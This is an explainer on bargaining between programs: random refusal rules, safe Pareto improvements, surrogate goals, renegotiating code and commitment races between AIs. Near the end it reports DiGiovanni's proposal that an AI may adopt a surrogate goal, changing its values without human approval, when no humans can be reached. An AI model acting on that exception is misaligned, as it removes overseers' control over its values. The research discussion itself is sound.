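One commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* asked how to extend the idea to more than two players. The natural extension of Armstrong's point gives each player the smallest share that any of the others thinks it deserves. One player can then harm all the others at once without losing anything itself. Suppose ten players divide 100 units, and nine of them think that everyone should get 10. The tenth thinks it should get 55 and each of the others 5. The tenth player gets 10, as it would have by agreeing, but the other nine get only 5 each, and 45 of the 100 units go to waste.

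Garrabrant's fair sets work for any finite number of players, but choosing the best shared outcome is harder with more than two. Suppose two players from the first example are joined by a third who has no actions but wants them both to do badly. Any change that helps the first two hurts the third. So no outcome is better than another for everyone, and even mutual defection counts as one of the best, which means the third player's preferences alone are enough to block cooperation.

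This was a serious problem for *Cooperative Oracles* because the series covered all possible programs at once. For every program with some set of preferences, another has exactly the opposite preferences, so every outcome would count as best.

Garrabrant's solution was to consider only the players who matter to each other. Each player lists the players on whom its payoff and its idea of fairness depend. The procedure starts with a group that depends on nobody outside it, finds an outcome that is best for that group, and fixes the group's actions. It then moves to players who depend on the first group, and so on. The first two players in the example don't depend on the bystander, so they cooperate whatever the bystander wants.

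With infinitely many players, this procedure may have no player to start from. *Cooperative Oracles* describes an endless chain with no first player, in which each player depends on the one before it. For any outcome, some player further back could still get a higher payoff. Garrabrant therefore settled for outcomes that are arbitrarily close to being best for each player, and proved that such outcomes always exist.

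The division into players who matter and players who don't was also too crude. A commenter changed the example so that the third player must give a gift worth 0.0000000001 to one of the other two, and can choose which. Now everyone's payoff depends on everyone else, so the procedure has to count the third player's preferences, and mutual defection is again among the best outcomes, even though the first two players should clearly ignore someone with so little influence. Garrabrant agreed and wrote that he and his colleagues had not worked out how to handle this. Another commenter proposed measuring dependence by how much one player's decisions can change another's payoff, but any such measure would still need a rule for how much influence is enough.

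Garrabrant later stopped working on the series. He had described its main achievement as turning the group's problem of finding a fair split into a separate problem for each player, which only has to specify what it considers fair for itself. He wrote that the question of how a player should do that was "still wide open".

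## Can refusing at random do the same work?

An agent can also prevent others from gaining through unfair claims by sometimes accepting an unfair offer as it stands and sometimes refusing it. If B insists on (9, 14), A can accept with a certain probability and otherwise defect in every round, instead of looking for another outcome that is worse for both. A chooses the probability so that B expects no more than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with A.

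### How often A can accept

Let f be what B gets at A's fair point, b what B gets under its own offer, and d what B gets without a deal. If A accepts with probability p, B expects pb + (1 − p)d. This is no more than f as long as

p ≤ (f − d) / (b − d).

The limit is B's gain from the deal A considers fair, divided by B's gain from the deal B asks for. For the offer (9, 14), that is (12 − 8)/(14 − 8), or 2/3. A then expects ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 8, which is about 8.67, and B expects 12.

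If A accepts exactly 2/3 of the time, B loses nothing by insisting, so a pirate would still insist. A should therefore accept slightly less often. If A accepts 66 percent of the time, B's expected payoff from insisting is 11.96.

### From a comment to a novel

The idea of refusing at random appeared in 2013 in a comment on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In Yudkowsky's example, A thinks (12, 12) is fair and B thinks (11, 13) is. The commenter suggested that A accept (11, 13) with 80 percent probability. Both get 8 if A refuses, so B expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and A expects 10.4. When someone objected that this still made A exploitable, a reply suggested reducing B's expected payoff to a little less than 12.

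Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) describes a similar rule for a responder who thinks an even split of $10 is fair. The responder accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability 5/(10 − q), raised to the power 1.01. Without the exponent, this is the formula above, since both players get nothing if there is no deal. The exponent makes the responder accept slightly less often. An offer of $4 succeeds about 83 percent of the time and gives the proposer $4.99 on average, while an offer of $1 succeeds about 55 percent of the time and gives the proposer $4.97.

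Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution on the Pareto frontier removes the incentive to lie about one's utilities. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that removes that incentive and stays as close to the frontier as possible. He suggested this one informally and didn't derive it from any theory of rational choice.

The rule later appeared in Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash*, where children learn to divide 12 sweets. They accept a 7 to 5 split with a probability slightly less than 6/7, and an 8 to 4 split with a probability a little further below 6/8. They don't see refusal as retaliation, because the other child may have made an honest mistake about what was fair.

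In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) extends the rule from the novel to other games, hoping to make races to commit first pointless. One example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if neither does they get −100 each. Samin treats 2 as the fair payoff for each driver, which they can get on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver insists on going straight, the other can swerve with a probability of up to (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97 percent. The remaining 3 percent chance of a crash is enough to cancel the insistent driver's gain. The other driver then expects about −3.8, which is worse than the −1 for always swerving but better than the −100 for never swerving.

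### Why Armstrong's point is better for A

For A and B, Armstrong's point is (9, 12), which gives B the same as random refusal does and gives A a third of a unit more. The gap exists for milder claims as well:

| B's offer | Highest probability of accepting | A expects | B expects | A gets at Armstrong's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 12⅔) | 6/7 | 10.57 | 12 | 11 |
| (10, 13⅓) | 3/4 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
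| (9, 14) | 2/3 | 8.67 | 12 | 9 |

Random refusal can only mix B's offer of (9, 14) with no deal. Each time A refuses, B loses 6 and A loses 1. The lottery for Armstrong's point also includes (12, 12), with a probability of 10 percent. Replacing (9, 14) with (12, 12) lowers B's payoff by 2 and raises A's by 3.

But that lottery needs B's cooperation, and often one side can only say yes or no to the other's offer. Yudkowsky gives the example of a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. Suppose the owner thinks $6,500 is fair, which would give each of them a gain of $1,500, but the buyer offers $5,300, which would give the buyer a gain of $2,700. Someone selling paperclips could respond by selling fewer. The owner can't sell five ninths of a car, but can accept the offer with a probability of just under five ninths.

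The responder in the ultimatum game is in the same position. If the proposer keeps $6 and offers $4, Armstrong's point would give the proposer $5 and the responder $4, and waste the remaining dollar. But the responder cannot destroy just one dollar of the proposer's money. Refusing at random lowers the responder's own expected payoff from $4 to $3.33.

The commenter who suggested the 80 percent rule also thought of giving the waste to a third agent. In the ultimatum game, the third agent would get the spare dollar, and the players would have a reason to include it because each could be the third agent in someone else's dispute. However, the third agent could bribe the proposer. If it secretly gives back 50 cents, the proposer ends up with $5.50 and profits from the unfair offer.

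### Simpler rules and harsher ones

A commenter on Samin's essay proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which is easier to remember. A proposer who offers a share x then expects x(1 − x) of the total, which is highest when x is one half. This encourages even splits, but it wastes far more money than necessary. An offer of $4 out of $10 succeeds 40 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, and an offer of $1 succeeds 10 percent of the time instead of 55. Taken literally, the rule makes the responder refuse half of all even splits, so each player expects only $2.50. It also encourages an even split when the responder considers a different split fair.

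Someone who wants more than half might try a steeper curve. In the discussion of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using Yudkowsky's rule in ordinary life, one commenter asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the *square* of the share offered. The proposer's best offer is then two thirds of the money. But the responder accepts this offer only four ninths of the time and so expects $2.96, less than an even split would have given.

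Another commenter there doubted that the randomness does anything useful. They argued that a rational proposer has just as much reason to be fair if the responder refuses every offer below half, and that an optimistic proposer may make an unfair offer in the hope that a random responder will accept it. This is right against an opportunist, because A gets 12 under either policy. But refusing at random helps A when B sincerely disagrees about what is fair. If B thinks (11, 12⅔) is fair, A gets 8 by always refusing and about 10.57 by refusing at random.

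The worry about optimists is more serious, because the rule leaves little margin for error. Under Yudkowsky's curve, an offer of $4 has an 83 percent chance of being accepted. A proposer who thinks the chance is 84 percent expects to make $5.04 from it, and so prefers it to an even split. Responders can protect themselves by refusing more often, but this costs more when the disagreement is sincere.

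People do refuse more often than the formula requires. Yudkowsky cites an experiment with these acceptance rates:

| Offer out of $10 | Responders who accepted | Highest rate that doesn't reward the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 79% | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | 63% |
| $1 | 20% | 56% |

These are proportions of people, so each person may have had a fixed threshold rather than refusing at random. A proposer who doesn't know which responder it has met faces the same odds either way. Some responders were also more generous than the overall proportions suggest. Among people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it, 92 percent accepted $4. A proposer facing them did better with the unfair offer, expecting $5.52 from offering $4 and $4.95 from offering $5.

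Yudkowsky suggests that harsh refusals, like a higher penalty rate, may make sense because some partners are soft. He calls soft responders "doves". Suppose most responders accept $3 70 percent of the time, and doves accept it 90 percent of the time. The proposer expects $4.90 from the others and $6.30 from doves, so offering $3 pays once more than 1 in 14 responders are doves. If the others accepted only 45 percent of the time, as people in the experiment did, doves would have to make up about 59 percent of responders for the offer to pay.

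### When both sides refuse at random

So far only A has used the rule. The commenter who suggested it in 2013 thought that if B used it too, the agents would end up with (11, 12) in the example where B wants (11, 13). We can check this.

A accepts (11, 13) with probability 80 percent. By the same formula, B accepts (12, 12) with probability (11 − 8)/(12 − 8), or 75 percent. Suppose they draw independently, and toss a coin to choose between the two deals if each would accept the other's.

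| Who accepts the other's deal | Probability | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | (11½, 12½) |
| Only A | 20% | (11, 13) |
| Only B | 15% | (12, 12) |
| Neither | 5% | (8, 8) |

A expects 11.3 and B expects 12.3. Both do better than the commenter thought, but B gains by claiming (11, 13), since agreeing with A would give it only 12. The commenter's (11, 12) is Armstrong's point. The agents can't reach it with the two independent draws, but they can with a joint lottery that selects (12, 12) 37.5 percent of the time, (11, 13) 50 percent of the time and no deal 12.5 percent of the time.

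The mistake is in d, B's fallback payoff. A set the limit of 80 percent by assuming that B gets 8 whenever A refuses, but B may then accept A's deal and get 12. B loses less from a refusal than A thought, so A has to refuse more often.

The same thing happens with (9, 14). A accepts it with probability 2/3, B accepts (12, 12) with probability 1/4, and their average payoffs are (9.25, 12.17). If A lowered its probability to about 65 percent and B to about 15 percent, they would get exactly Armstrong's point, (9, 12). But each probability is right only if the other agent uses the matching one, so neither agent can set its own without knowing the other's.

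This complication doesn't arise in the ultimatum game, where only one player makes an offer, but the proposer can still randomize when the responder demands too much. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) considers a responder who refuses anything below $8. If the proposer offers $8 with a probability just under 5/8, and less than $8 otherwise, the responder expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for an even split. The proposer expects only about $1.25, but that is better than nothing.

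### When the other side can try again

Repeated offers are the main difficulty for random refusal. Suppose a proposer asks for $9 out of $10 and, if the responder refuses, offers an even split. Samin points out that the proposer gets $9 about half the time and $5 the rest, which averages $7. (If the chance of getting $9 is exactly 5/9, the average is $7.22.) The responder can't prevent this by refusing all later unfair offers, because the even split is fair.

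A commenter had described an even worse case with the 12 jellychips. The proposer first asks for 11, then for 10 if the responder refuses, and so on down to 6. If the responder treats each offer as a new game, the proposer eventually gets a deal and averages about 10.3 of the 12.

B can do the same to A by offering (9, 14) first and (12, 12) after a refusal. If A accepts the first offer with probability 2/3, B expects 13⅓ and A expects 10.

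The formula still works if d is B's expected payoff after a refusal. If B is certain to offer (12, 12) next, d is 12, f − d is zero, and A should never accept (9, 14). If B is only 50% likely to offer (12, 12), d is 10 and A can accept (9, 14) half the time.

Samin proposes two ways to deal with this in practice. If the other side makes an offer before hearing about the rule, an agent can refuse it outright, explain the rule, and warn that a random refusal will end the negotiation. Or the agent can turn down early offers and ask for more than a fair share until the other side makes its best offer, then make the random draw once, on that offer. Either way, the other side has nothing left to try after a random refusal.

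The commenter objected that this also blocks honest new offers. A buyer whose offer has failed may try another seller, find the deal there worse than expected, and come back with better terms. Either side may also learn more about what the goods are worth. An agent that never reopens a negotiation loses these trades, but reopening whenever the other side claims to have learned something encourages false claims. The commenter couldn't see a policy that allows honest new offers without being exploitable.

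Readable code helps because A can check whether B's program would make another offer and adjust its own probability of refusing. It helps less if B's owner can replace the program after a refusal.

### What the agents have to know

To calculate the limit, A needs to know B's payoffs from B's own offer, from A's fair point and from no deal. As with the descending list, A doesn't have to compare B's utilities with its own, but a mistake about any of these payoffs can make an unfair claim profitable. If B secretly has an alternative worth 10 when there is no deal, the limit for (9, 14) falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If A doesn't know about the alternative and accepts two thirds of the time, B's expected payoff is 12.67, so B has a reason to hide its alternatives. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse altogether, and one with partial knowledge to accept only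 as often as it can be sure is safe.

B also has to believe that A will follow the draw. Even when the draw requires A to refuse, A would gain 1 by accepting (9, 14), and if B expects A to give in, the rule no longer deters B. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a version of this problem that its author met at work. Before a performance review, he told his boss that he would stay with certainty if he got the top rating, with 90 percent probability after an average one, and with lower probabilities after worse ones. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed, but his boss didn't see the roll. He had offered to publish a hash of the random seed, a scrambled version that would let his boss check afterwards that he hadn't changed the number, but his boss thought this was unnecessary.

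An employee could try many seeds in private and publish the hash of one that gives the answer he wants, so a hash alone wouldn't have been enough for a suspicious boss. If the boss then adds a number, and the result depends on both the seed and that number, neither person can choose the outcome.

In the four-round game, random refusal needs a coin that both agents can see, like any other lottery. If A drew in private and defected throughout while B played its part of (9, 14), A would get 17 and B would get 2. With a shared coin, they can also run the lottery for Armstrong's point, or for an outcome just below it, which leaves A better off without making B worse off.

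## Would self-interested agents choose such a rule?

The rules so far work well when both agents follow them. But A and B must each submit a program before seeing the other's. A self-interested agent will pick the program that looks best for itself against those it expects to meet, which may not be the one that serves both agents best.

Suppose A is choosing between two programs. One claims (12, 12) but falls back on Armstrong's point, (9, 12), if B disagrees. The other makes a bare demand, which means it insists on (12, 12) and otherwise defects throughout. B's program will accept the fallback if A offers it, so offering it gets A 9 for certain. A thinks B's program might also be soft, meaning that it would give in to a bare demand. A bare demand gets A 12 from a soft program and 8 from any other, so it is better on average if A puts the chance of a soft program above one quarter. By the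 same reasoning, B should make a bare demand for (9, 14) if it puts the chance that A is soft above two thirds. If both are this optimistic, both make bare demands and they get (8, 8).

Each agent chose the best program given what it believed about the other, but those beliefs were false. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues use it instead of Nash equilibrium because they want to study agents who fail to coordinate. To show that self-interested agents would adopt a rule, they must show that each agent would prefer it under a wide range of beliefs about the other, including false ones.

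### Softening the failure without changing the demands

One approach leaves the agents' demands alone and changes only what happens when those demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They consider players who have representatives play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions. The players don't know how their representatives will play and don't assign probabilities to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can still find new instructions that are sure to leave all of them at least as well off as the original ones would.

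A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how all parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could agree to hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had by fighting. Both would avoid the damage of a war. They would have to agree on how likely each was to win, but not on who deserves the territory. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

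Another example is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives its successor so that threats will target the new goal instead of the original one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

Countries can't read each other's source code, so they would need some other way to make the lottery binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that anyone can check afterwards from what the players did. For example, a player might promise not to use certain actions, or the players might first play a "token game", in which they only announce moves, and promise to let its result determine what they do in the real game.

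The main difficulty is that a conflict usually has many safe Pareto improvements. One country may accept only a lottery whose odds match each side's chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only an even chance. Both countries would prefer either lottery to war, but if neither gives way, they fight anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The countries still disagree about what is fair, but now they disagree about lotteries instead of territory.

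### The least that an efficient deal gives each player

The Pareto meet minimum gives each player the least it gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the earlier example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, the three slots are worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and failing to agree is worth (0, 0). The efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The least either player gets in any of these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), the same as slot 3. Slot 3 is better for both players than no meeting, but it is inefficient because a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is worth (2, 2) on average.

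The economist Matthew Rabin used this minimum in 1994 to study what players can achieve through non-binding talk before they play. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he found that talk guarantees each player at least its share of the minimum in a bargaining problem if the players know each other's strategies, apart from any randomness in them. The guarantee disappears under a weaker assumption that doesn't require this knowledge. Vasco Santos reached similar results in 2000 for players who take turns to speak.

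Rabin's guarantee therefore fails when players misjudge each other, which is how A and B ended up at (8, 8). DiGiovanni and colleagues used programs that read each other's code to get a guarantee that holds despite such mistakes.

### Programs that renegotiate

Their construction starts with the program that a player would have submitted anyway, which they call its default. They then put this program inside a larger one, which works as follows:

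1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, find a replacement that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the other program has chosen the same replacement, play this side's part of it. Otherwise, do what the default would have done.

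In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1's default demands slot 1 and player 2's demands slot 2. These defaults would clash, giving payoffs of (0, 0). If both programs specify slot 3 as the replacement for a clash, the players get (1, 1) instead, without either lowering its demand. If player 2's default had accepted slot 1, the payoffs would have been (3, 1), which is efficient, so the programs would have had nothing to renegotiate.

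If both players choose the same replacements, this is a safe Pareto improvement for any pair of defaults. But it doesn't solve the selection problem. If player 1 chooses slot 3 and player 2 chooses the coin toss worth (2, 2), the replacements don't match and the players don't meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of replacement outcomes that it would accept. Suppose player 1 accepts (3, 1) and everything that is no better than (3, 1) for either player. If player 2 does the same with (1, 3), the two sets share only outcomes that give neither player more than 1, and the best of these is (1, 1). If player 2's set also includes (3, 1), player 1 gets 3. Player 1 can announce the same set in both cases, so it doesn't have to guess which kind of partner it will meet.

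When the overlap contains several outcomes, the programs use a shared rule to pick one that is efficient among them. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to quarrel over this rule, because neither should expect to gain from one choice rather than another. Whatever players can achieve with one rule they can also achieve with another, by announcing different sets. They still have to settle on a rule, just as they have to settle on a programming language.

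The sets must also depend on the other player's program. Suppose the two sets overlap only at (2, 0.8), and player 1 adds (1, 1) in case it meets a tougher opponent. If player 2 also accepts (1, 1), the picking rule may select it, since neither outcome is better for both players, leaving player 1 with 1 instead of 2. Player 1 can avoid this if its program reads player 2's first and offers (1, 1) only when the players would otherwise fail to agree.

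### Why the extra outcomes seem to cost nothing

DiGiovanni and colleagues specify which outcomes a player should add. Its program works out what both players would get without the addition. It then adds outcomes that meet two conditions:

- The player itself gets at least what it would have got anyway, and at least its share of the Pareto meet minimum.
- The other player gets exactly its own share of the minimum, or what it would have got anyway if that is more.

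After a clash at (0, 0), player 1 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which lotteries between slots 3 and 1 can produce. Player 2 adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two additions have only (1, 1) in common, so the players meet in slot 3 if nothing else overlaps. If they would instead have agreed on (2, 0.8), player 1 adds only the outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), so it never offers to take less than 2.

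If player 2's set stays fixed, the addition can hurt player 1 only through the picking rule. If player 2 accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If player 2 accepts some of them and the programs would otherwise have clashed, player 1 gets something at least as good as the clash. If the programs had already reached an agreement, every added outcome is at least as good for both players as that agreement. The picking rule could still switch to an outcome that is worse for one of them, so the researchers require a rule that never does this when such outcomes join the overlap.

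Player 1 therefore never loses by adding these outcomes, as long as player 2's program doesn't respond by accepting less. Player 1 gains if there is any chance that player 2 will clash with it and then accept (1, 1).

Theorem 3 of the paper applies to any two programs that are each best for their owner, given the owner's beliefs, but that leave at least one player below the Pareto meet minimum. If both players add the outcomes described above, the new programs are still best given the same beliefs, and both players get at least the minimum. The theorem doesn't strictly prove that anyone would switch, because the old programs were also best given those beliefs. The researchers assume that a player who expects to do equally well with either program will choose the one that accepts more outcomes.

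Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, put the main requirements into words:

- The players know all the payoffs.
- They commit independently, so that neither expects its choice of program to influence the other's, or takes account of such an influence. (Agents that commit at different times raise further problems.)
- Each can trust that the other will do what its code implies.
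- No player believes that others will bargain harder because it has added the extra outcomes.

### The belief that nobody will punish a softer program

The theorem depends mostly on its requirement about beliefs. In the example at the start of this section, A preferred the bare demand because it thought a soft B would give way only if A offered no fallback. The requirement rules out this belief. If a soft B gave way whether or not A offered a fallback, A would get 12 from soft programs and 9 from the rest by offering one, compared with 12 and 8 from the bare demand.

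Even the researchers' own example violates the requirement if we read it literally. Player 1 insists on slot 1 because it expects to meet a program that gives way only when its opponent's code is exactly "always Slot 1". If player 1 puts this demand inside a program that renegotiates, the code no longer matches and the other program stops giving way, so player 1 would expect to lose by renegotiating. The theorem applies only if the other program detects the demand inside the longer program and responds to it in the same way.

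DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that player 2 has no reason to bargain harder. None of the added outcomes is better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than what they would have got anyway, so player 2 can't use them to gain at player 1's expense.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a gap in this argument. Player 1's program makes its offer to any program that renegotiates, however hard that program bargains, so player 2 risks little by demanding more. Suppose that without the offer, player 2 would have accepted slot 1, because 1 is better than 0. Once player 1 offers (1, 1) after a clash, player 2 gets 1 whether or not it gives way. It may as well demand slot 2, which gives it 3 if player 1 gives way. If player 1 doesn't give way, they clash, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 3.

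Critics found the same weakness in Armstrong's point, where B could take 3 units from A without losing anything. *Update for readers*, a note added to the essay by Macé and colleagues, concedes that the argument is "pretty questionable" as the paper states it. The proposed fix is to offer the extra outcomes only to programs that don't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works.

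### Why the guarantee goes no further

The players stay at (1, 1) after a clash, even though both prefer (2, 2), because if player 1 offered (2, 2) at that point, player 2 would have a reason to cause a clash.

Suppose player 1 is 95 percent sure that player 2's set will include (3, 1), and thinks that otherwise player 2 will accept (1, 1) after a clash. If player 1 offers only the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), it expects a payoff of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9. Player 2 gets 1 in either case, so it gains nothing by leaving (3, 1) out of its set. If player 1 also offered (2, 2) to partners that refuse (3, 1), player 2 could refuse and get 2 instead of 1. Player 1 would then get 2 too, less than the 2.9 it expected.

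If player 2 has the same optimistic beliefs about player 1, neither offers (2, 2), and they end up at (1, 1). So there is no general guarantee of more than the minimum for players who may hold such beliefs. Players with other beliefs may well do better.

Several rounds of renegotiation don't help either. DiGiovanni and colleagues considered programs that start each round from the result of the previous one, and supposed that both players gain something in every round. A player who expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round will give up only a tiny amount in each round. The researchers prove that, for any number of rounds and any margin, however small, some beliefs that satisfy all the requirements of Theorem 3 leave the players within that margin of the minimum.

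### What the guarantee is worth to A and B

The Pareto meet minimum is most useful when failure is worse than complete surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 on average in a war. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to give up the whole territory and get 0. The minimum is therefore (0, 0), which gains neither country anything but spares both the losses of war. They likewise conclude that under mutually assured destruction, programs that guarantee the minimum will prevent annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

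The four-round prisoner's dilemma is different, because either agent can secure 8 by defecting throughout. The efficient outcomes run from (0, 20), where only B defects, to (20, 0), where only A does. The minimum over all of these outcomes is (0, 0), which is worse for both agents than no deal. If we count only the outcomes that are at least as good as no deal for both, the minimum is (8, 8), so the theorem guarantees A and B only what they would get from mutual defection.

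| Game and efficient outcomes counted | If bargaining fails | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game, all | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Two countries, all | (−50, −50) | (0, 0) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, all | (8, 8) | (0, 0) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no worse than no deal | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, from (12, 12) to (9, 14) | (8, 8) | (9, 12) |

The last row gives a more useful answer. It counts only the efficient outcomes between the agents' two fair points, so A never gets less than 9 and B never less than 12. After a clash, A's program would add every outcome from (9, 12) to (12, 12), and B's would add every outcome from (9, 12) to (9, 14). The only outcome both would add is (9, 12), which is Armstrong's point.

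But the game doesn't limit the agents to this range. If somebody built B to claim (8.1, 14.6), the range would widen and A's share of the minimum would fall to 8.1. The same could happen to B if somebody built A to claim (14.6, 8.1). So (9, 12) is a floor only for agents who agree that claims outside the range don't count, and that agreement already settles part of their dispute over fairness.

Macé and colleagues write that Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure also guarantees the Pareto meet minimum when everyone uses it. This is true in the unrestricted prisoner's dilemma, but the guarantee is weak there because any agent that refuses to take less than 8 also achieves it.

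Whether self-interested agents would choose such a rule in the Scheduling Game depends on the penalty. Suppose player 1 regards (3, 1) as fair, player 2 regards (1, 3) as fair, and both use a penalty rate r. Each lets the other have at most 1 − r × (3 − its own payoff), so each gets (1 − 3r)/(1 − r). At a rate of zero, which is Armstrong's version, each gets 1. At a rate of 0.1 each gets about 0.78, and at a rate of one third they get nothing. The players can still do better than the minimum if they disagree less. With fair points of (2½, 1½) and (1½, 2½), a rate of 0.1 gives each of them about 1.39.

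The restricted version of A and B's game gives the same result, because any positive penalty rate leaves both agents below (9, 12). The statement by Macé and colleagues therefore holds for Armstrong's proposal but not for Yudkowsky's stricter rule, which always takes a little more away.

The penalty gives player 2 a reason to give way that it wouldn't have if player 1 offered the full minimum after every clash. At a rate of 0.1, player 2 gets 1 by agreeing that (3, 1) is fair and only 0.78 by insisting on (1, 3).

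Macé and colleagues also point out that Yudkowsky didn't prove that each agent would choose his procedure for itself. They are right, but their own proof depends on the belief that Finnveden questioned.

### Whether a softer failure makes agents demand more

A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off as long as the original strategies stay the same. But an agent that expects failure to do less harm may choose a more aggressive strategy. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. DiGiovanni treats it as an open problem in the April 2026 agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI.

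A and B's game shows how much damage this could do. Suppose B thinks A has an even chance of giving way to a demand for (9, 14). If a clash leads to (8, 8), B expects 11 from making the demand and 12 from accepting A's terms, so it accepts (12, 12). Now suppose the fallback changes the outcome of a clash to (9, 12). B then expects 13 from the demand, so it makes the demand. A gets 9 whether or not it gives way, which is 3 less than it would have got without the fallback, even though the fallback improves the outcome of a clash for both players.

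DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. He offers two ways to make this condition precise:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other agent hadn't taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other agent wouldn't take part.

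An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 percent of a pie whether or not its partner takes part, but it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the partner would stay out. B also meets only the first condition in the example above. It submits its program before it can read A's, so its demand for (9, 14) can't depend on whether A really offers a fallback, but B makes this demand only because it expects A to offer one.

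Participation independence holds automatically when agents choose their programs independently. Together with the beliefs that Theorem 3 requires, it makes each agent willing to take part. A would be willing because B's demand is already fixed when the programs interact, so if A holds out, it gets 9 with the fallback and 8 without it. A's problem is that B counted on the fallback, and A can't solve this by withdrawing it at the last moment.

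Foreknowledge independence would prevent the problem. Some researchers consider it important, but DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring it is less clear. One advantage is that it limits the harm if developers give their AI a safe Pareto improvement and other AIs refuse to use it. The AI won't have raised its demands in the hope that the others would use it, so the attempt won't have made conflict more likely.

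The order of decisions may matter too. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If someone sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, nothing they care about is at risk when they choose how much to demand.

### What else the 2026 agenda leaves open

Theorem 3 assumes that agents examine each other's programs in detail, but an agent may deliberately look at less, because a partner may be able to exploit an agent that adjusts its demands to everything it learns. It might check only whether the partner uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder if so. The belief that nobody will punish a softer program would then be false. A summary of newer work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists a related obstacle, that the choice to take part or stay out may signal aggressiveness.

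The theorem also requires agents to verify how a program would have behaved in encounters that never took place. For example, A may want proof that B would have made the same demand if A hadn't offered a fallback. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might require less verification. If an AI adopted one and then handled all its own bargaining, its partners could check that its goals had changed instead of examining every response it might have made. He lists this as a question for research.

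Finally, agents may lose the option before they can use it. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that early AIs or their developers will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. He also reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background.

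## What if the other side commits first or makes threats?

The guarantee for agents who commit independently doesn't cover a partner that commits first. Suppose B submits a program that insists on (9, 14) and otherwise defects in every round, and A reads it before choosing its own program. A can accept 9 or refuse and get 8. If A cares only about its payoff in this encounter, it accepts, and B gets 14 instead of 12 because it made its demand without looking at A's code.

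### The race to commit

A can see this coming, so it wants to commit before B does. Researchers call this a commitment race. In the game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, who then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Such a race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other. B's demand succeeds if A's choice depends on it and B's own choice doesn't depend on A's. An agent that fixes its demand before thinking about its partner has in effect moved first, even if it acts later. This puts agents under pressure to commit early, when they know the least.

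The two AIs in DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda that each demand 60 percent of a resource could clash this way. Each can lock a successor into its demand, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before they can verify, and discover the clash when neither can back down.

This can happen even if neither AI is greedy. Suppose each commits to punishing bullying, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. In the asymmetric game, where B loses an extra 1 a round under mutual defection, A might ask for the 13.3 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it. B might regard anything above A's Nash share of 12⅔ as bullying. They end up with (8, 4), even though both have a respectable principle.

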